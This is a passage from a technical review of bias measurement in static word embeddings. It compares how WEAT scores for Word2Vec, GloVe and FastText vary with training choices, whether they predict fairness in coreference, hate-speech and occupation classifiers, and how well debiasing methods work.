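Averaging over several pairs helps, but the result still depends on which words are used. Dev and Phillips computed one gender direction from word pairs and another from common first names in the same GloVe vectors. The cosine between them was 0.81, so they were 36 degrees apart.

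The choice of names is a particular weakness of the career test. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) tested GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, using longer lists of work and family words. Among the original names, male names were clearly closer to work and female names to family. With a much larger set of baby names, only minor differences remained. A near-maximum score on the original test may therefore reflect those 16 names more than men's and women's names in general.

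Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 papers on bias. They measured how close different lists of female words lay to unpleasant words in embeddings trained on book reviews. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romances, but the results varied widely for reviews of history and biography. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the experiments from scratch and confirmed most of the findings.

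The formula used to measure bias matters too. Du and colleagues compared cosine differences, RIPA and a count of male-leaning and female-leaning neighbours. Across words, the three scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. But the formulas mostly gave conflicting results for how a single word's score changes from one gendered pair to another.

### The effects side by side

The science and arts test allows the most direct comparison, because researchers have used it for nearly every kind of change:

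| What changed | Embeddings | Effect on the WEAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | GloVe, New York Times (Brunet and colleagues) | standard deviation 0.12 |
| Method | GloVe and CBOW, New York Times (Brunet and colleagues) | 0.21 |
| Vector length | CBOW, Wikipedia (Rai and Awekar) | standard deviation 0.36 |
| Method | CBOW and FastText, Wikipedia (Lauscher and colleagues) | 0.49 or 0.91 |
| Text | Google News and Twitter (Chaloner and Maldonado) | 0.51 |
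| Window | PubMed, 2 and 30 (Chaloner and Maldonado) | 0.61 |
| 0.7% of the articles, chosen for their influence | CBOW, New York Times (Brunet and colleagues) | 1.24 |

The table gives only a rough scale, because it mixes standard deviations with gaps between two scores and includes extreme vector lengths that few researchers use. The results for Direct Bias and for single words cannot be placed on this scale because they use other units.

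In Lauscher and Glavaš's Wikipedia vectors, the gap of 0.14 between the methods on mathematics and arts could be chance if seeds matter as much there as in the New York Times vectors. The gap on science and arts is too large for that, but CBOW does not seem to score consistently lower than GloVe. It scored well below GloVe on Wikipedia but above it on the New York Times with matched settings (1.35 against 1.14). Even on Wikipedia, Rai and Awekar's CBOW vectors averaged 1.26, close to GloVe's 1.28 in the earlier study.

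The gaps in racial bias scores of 1.44 to 1.76 between GloVe and the other two methods on Wikipedia are far larger than chance variation between runs. But CBOW's score on European-American and African-American names was −0.28 or lower in Lauscher and Glavaš's study and averaged 0.76 in Rai and Awekar's. Two studies of the same method on the same encyclopedia can therefore differ by about 1, apart from any artefact of name frequency.

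### A fairer comparison

A well-controlled comparison would give all three methods the same processed text, vocabulary and vector length. It would delete some occurrences of frequent words once, before training, so that every method trained on the same pronouns. It would match the weighting of distant words as well as the window size, because GloVe gives those words less weight than Word2Vec does. Word2Vec and FastText would both use skip-gram with the same noise distribution, and FastText would run with and without subwords. The researchers would test GloVe's word vectors both alone and added to its context vectors. They would train each method until its scores settled, because the same number of passes does not train every method equally.

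The researchers would then repeat everything with several seeds and several resamples of the documents, using the same resamples for each method. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.12, estimating the difference between two methods to within 0.1 takes about a dozen runs of each. They would also vary the word lists, vector length and window, and check whether the methods stay in the same order. Brunet and colleagues come closest to this design, with repeated runs and several matched settings. However, they compared only GloVe and CBOW, and they aimed to trace bias to documents rather than to rank the methods.

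## Does a lower bias score in one method lead to fairer results in use?

WEAT measures bias only in the vectors. Researchers test whether a system that uses them is fair by comparing its errors for different groups, usually in precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of true cases that it finds). If a program that screens job applications recognises 80% of the qualified men and 70% of the qualified women, its recall gap is 10 percentage points.

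A lower bias score does not reliably lead to fairer results. The two are closely linked in one task, provided the bias test uses the same words as the task, but hardly linked in another. In the few figures that compare Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText directly, lower bias scores do not consistently match fairer results.

### Raising and lowering the bias on purpose

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier test of this link when they wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained skip-gram Word2Vec and FastText, but not GloVe, and changed the bias in each embedding in two ways:

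- Dataset balancing changes the training text. To lower the bias, it deletes some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper. To raise the bias, it deletes some that contradict a stereotype. They never removed more than 5% of the text.
- Attract-Repel changes the vectors after training. To lower the bias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". To raise it, it does the reverse.

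They then used the vectors in systems for two tasks, without letting the systems adjust them. The first task was coreference resolution, which means working out which noun a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", along with versions that swap the pronoun. A fair system should do equally well on both versions. The second task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. They tested coreference only in English because the gendered endings of Spanish job titles would reveal the answer.

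The table shows how WEAT scores correlated with the gaps in each task. A positive correlation means that lower WEAT scores came with smaller gaps.

| Task | Word2Vec | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive | none significant |
| English hate speech, gender | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech, women | none | moderate negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | negative for precision | positive for recall, with dataset balancing only |

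In English hate speech, recall showed two opposite trends that are not visible in the overall result. The correlation was positive when the vectors were changed with Attract-Repel and negative when they were changed by dataset balancing. Both trends were stronger for FastText.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that FastText behaves less predictably because its words share subword units. This can explain the results of dataset balancing, which requires retraining, but it explains less about the results of Attract-Repel, which adjusts whole-word vectors after training.

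The two methods also gave different results before any change to the bias. With FastText vectors, precision in English was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With Word2Vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower. Recall was 6 points lower for hate speech aimed at men with both methods. The choice of method therefore reversed the precision gap and left the recall gap unchanged, although such gaps may also vary between training runs.

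### Testing the words that the task uses

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of test had measured different stereotypes. The WEAT lists cover careers, mathematics and science, while WinoBias is about jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings of varying bias and took new WEAT lists from the task data. For coreference, the lists were the WinoBias jobs and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". The table gives the range of correlations across their measures of each gap:

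| WEAT word lists and task | Word2Vec | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gender lists, coreference | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Words from WinoBias, coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Words from the tweets, hate speech by gender | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Words from the tweets, hate speech by race | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

With matching words, WEAT scores correlated with the coreference gap as closely for FastText as for Word2Vec, so subwords alone do not remove the correlation. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on the test data in language models, where a strong correlation disappeared when the bias measure and the task used different datasets.

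The high correlations have limits. Katô and Miyao made large, deliberate changes to the bias of the job words they then tested, whereas differences between ordinary embeddings are smaller and involve many words at once. They also calculated the correlations separately for each method, so the results do not show that a FastText embedding with a lower score than a Word2Vec embedding would make a fairer system. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the Word2Vec coreference system had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

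For hate speech, matching the words hardly helped. Katô and Miyao suspect this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the associations of single words are a poor guide to the system's decision. Coreference is closer to what WEAT measures, since a coreference system has to link a pronoun to a job.

Research on large language models has found the same problem. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes weak correlations in some studies that retrain a model for a task and stronger ones in some that only prompt it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a bias score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

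### Three published embeddings in one coreference system

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) compare all three methods directly in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*. They used Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News, GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, and FastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and news. Their debiasing method trains a small network to bring each vector closer to the word's dictionary definition while keeping most of its original content.

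They report WinoBias results separately for two kinds of sentence. Some require knowledge of the situation, as in the example of the physician and the secretary. In others, grammar settles the answer: in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" cannot be the secretary. Each cell gives the value before and after debiasing, with the gaps in F1 points out of 100:

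| Measure | Word2Vec | GloVe | FastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family | 1.91, 1.87 | 1.86, 1.85 | 1.65, 1.42 |
| WEAT, mathematics and arts | 0.85, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.82 | 1.14, 0.86 |
| WEAT, science and arts | 1.18, 0.96 | 1.21, 1.44 | 1.16, 0.88 |
| Gap, situation decides | 20.2, 18.9 | 19.9, 17.4 | 18.1, 18.1 |
| Gap, grammar decides | 6.8, 6.2 | 13.6, 12.5 | 8.7, 6.1 |

Before debiasing, GloVe had by far the lowest bias score on mathematics, but its gap was twice Word2Vec's on sentences where grammar determines the answer. The GloVe system also had the lowest average F1 on those sentences, 72.8 against 81.3 for Word2Vec and 79.5 for FastText. Its larger gap may therefore come as much from the system missing grammatical clues as from stronger stereotypes in the vectors.

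Debiasing sometimes moved the bias score and the coreference gap in opposite directions. GloVe's scores on mathematics and science rose, but both of its coreference gaps shrank. All three FastText scores fell, but its gap stayed at 18.1 on sentences where the situation decides whom the pronoun refers to. The mathematics and science lists contain none of the jobs in WinoBias, which fits Katô and Miyao's objection. The table can't be used to rank the methods because it covers only three embeddings, all trained on different texts.

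Fairness in use also depends on the rest of the system. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) reports that the coreference gap fell from 29% to 2.1% with debiased GloVe vectors and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of sentences to the training data. The system also used contextual embeddings that had not been debiased.

### When debiasing makes a job classifier less fair

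*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studied a task closer to recruitment, in which a program predicts a person's occupation from an online biography. Differences in recall between men and women followed the existing gender imbalance in each occupation, so such a program could make the imbalances worse.

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, used the same data, with 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations, to test debiased GloVe vectors. They calculated the difference in recall between women and men for each occupation, ignored its sign, and averaged the results:

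| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Average recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe vectors | 81.8% | 0.091 |
| Original vectors, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 |
| Hard-debiased vectors | 80.7% | 0.119 |
| Strongly debiased vectors | 81.7% | 0.069 |

Hard debiasing increased the gap by nearly a third. It removes the gender component from neutral words but keeps it in words such as "he" and "she". About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in the original vectors their small, varied gender components partly mask the signal from the pronouns. Removing them makes the person's gender easier to detect.

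Prost and colleagues checked this by training a second classifier to predict gender from the first one's internal representation of each biography. The second classifier was right 86% of the time with the original vectors, 88% with hard-debiased ones and 66% with strongly debiased ones. Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time.

Strong debiasing removes the gender direction from every word's vector and gives pairs such as "he" and "she" the same vector. Both steps were necessary for the best result. Removing the direction alone raised the gap to 0.103, and merging the pairs alone lowered it only to 0.080.

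A change that suits this classifier could harm another system. For example, a coreference program needs to distinguish "he" from "she" to link "she" to "Mary" and not to "John". Prost and colleagues tested only GloVe, with 100 numbers per vector, so their experiment does not show whether Word2Vec or FastText would respond the same way.

### Does bias removal work alike on each method?

A lower score may not lead to fairer results. Fersini and colleagues used hard debiasing to bring several WEAT results close to zero in all three methods, but *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that debiased vectors still contain most of the information about which words had leaned male or female.

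Gonen and Goldberg examined the Google News Word2Vec vectors after hard debiasing, and a gender-neutral version of GloVe from Zhao and colleagues, which changes the training objective so that gender information collects in the last number of each vector. Users can then drop that number. For each embedding, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by original bias, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. An algorithm then sorted the words into two clusters without using the original labels. In a second test, which Dwyer and colleagues later used, a classifier predicted the original gender bias of 4,000 words. Chance would give 50% in both tests.

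| Test | Word2Vec, original | Word2Vec, debiased | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original lean | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A system that learns to prefer one such group of words can therefore still discriminate by gender.

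The tests measure ordinary differences in topic as well as stereotypes. The most female words in the Word2Vec list included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male words included "rookie" and "training camp". Any good embedding should separate such topics. The results show that gender remains easy to recover, but not how much of the remaining gender information would harm anyone.

These results also don't show which method is easier to debias. Word2Vec kept more of the grouping in the cluster test and GloVe kept more in the classifier test, but the two embeddings had been debiased in different ways. A fairer comparison applies the same treatment to each, as *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) did for racial bias. Its method shrinks the directions along which a list of group-related words varies most. GloVe's WEAT score fell from 1.35 to 0.69 and remained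 significant. FastText's went from 0.41 to −0.27, and Word2Vec's moved further from zero, from −0.27 to −0.55. The same treatment was too weak for GloVe and moved the other two toward the opposite bias, although neither of their final scores was significant.

*Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) compares Word2Vec, GloVe and ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of vectors that also draws on a database of general knowledge. The researchers combined words for gender and race into more than 1,600 compound identities. They then reduced stereotypes about how warm and how competent a group is, and tested whether the vectors were still useful.

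Kocadag and colleagues' version of the Embedding Coherence Test compares word rankings before and after debiasing, so a score near 1 means that the rankings changed little. For the compound identities, Word2Vec, GloVe and Numberbatch all scored above 0.99. A high score is good only if the debiasing also removed the stereotypes, because debiasing that changed nothing would score exactly 1. The share of analogies completed correctly differed more, at about 3% for Word2Vec, 11% for GloVe and 13% for Numberbatch. Kocadag and colleagues give no comparable figures from before debiasing, so Word2Vec may have been worse from the start. They did not test the effect on any application, and they did not include FastText.

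### Building a system or measuring a text

A stereotype in the vectors is a fault in a system that uses them, but it may be the correct result for a researcher measuring the stereotypes in a text. If newspapers from 1950 consistently associate nurses with women, vectors trained on them should show the same association.

Such measurement is common in the social sciences. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes studies that use embeddings to trace the meanings of social class and changes in the meaning of being overweight. Ono and colleagues argue that the validity of these measurements is a matter of scientific integrity in several disciplines. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against judging systems by WEAT but consider it a good way to describe bias in human writing.

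One way to test the accuracy of bias measurements is to compare them with people's stated beliefs. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) asked 247 people to rate 57 identities, such as "nurse", "thug" and "judge", on 17 scales, including age, gender and power. They compared these ratings, and three earlier surveys, with 12 published embeddings, including sets from all three methods. The average correlation was 0.32. The choice of embedding could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, but no embedding was best on every scale, and nine of the 12 were best on at least one. The belief being measured mattered more than the method of measuring it. The vectors reflected beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race, and extreme, widely shared beliefs better than moderate ones.

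Debiasing can remove this accuracy. In the hard-debiased Word2Vec vectors, the correlation with surveyed beliefs about gender was 0.05 for the occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, but still 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's own set of identities. These vectors are therefore poor for measuring stereotypes, yet may still encode them. Strong debiasing gives "he" and "she" the same vector, so comparing the two cannot detect any stereotype in the text.

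A system can also be unfair in other ways even if its embedding scores low for one bias. Sweeney and Najafian found the least gender bias in Numberbatch, but Joseph and Morgan found that it was the only embedding to reflect people's beliefs about age consistently well. A system built on it could therefore discriminate by age.

Even without debiasing, the best method for measuring social bias may not be the best one to use in a system. If a method exaggerated every gender association by the same factor, correlations such as those in Friedman and colleagues' study of tweets would not weaken, but a system that used its vectors would be built on exaggerated stereotypes. Noise makes measurements less accurate, but in the biographies it removed some of the information about people's gender that the classifier could use.

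Word frequency also matters differently for studying stereotypes in text and for building a classifier. If GloVe places a common word closer to "he" only because both are frequent, a researcher who reports this as a stereotype is mistaken. The artefact can still affect a classifier's decisions in the same way as a real association, because the classifier can't separate the two.
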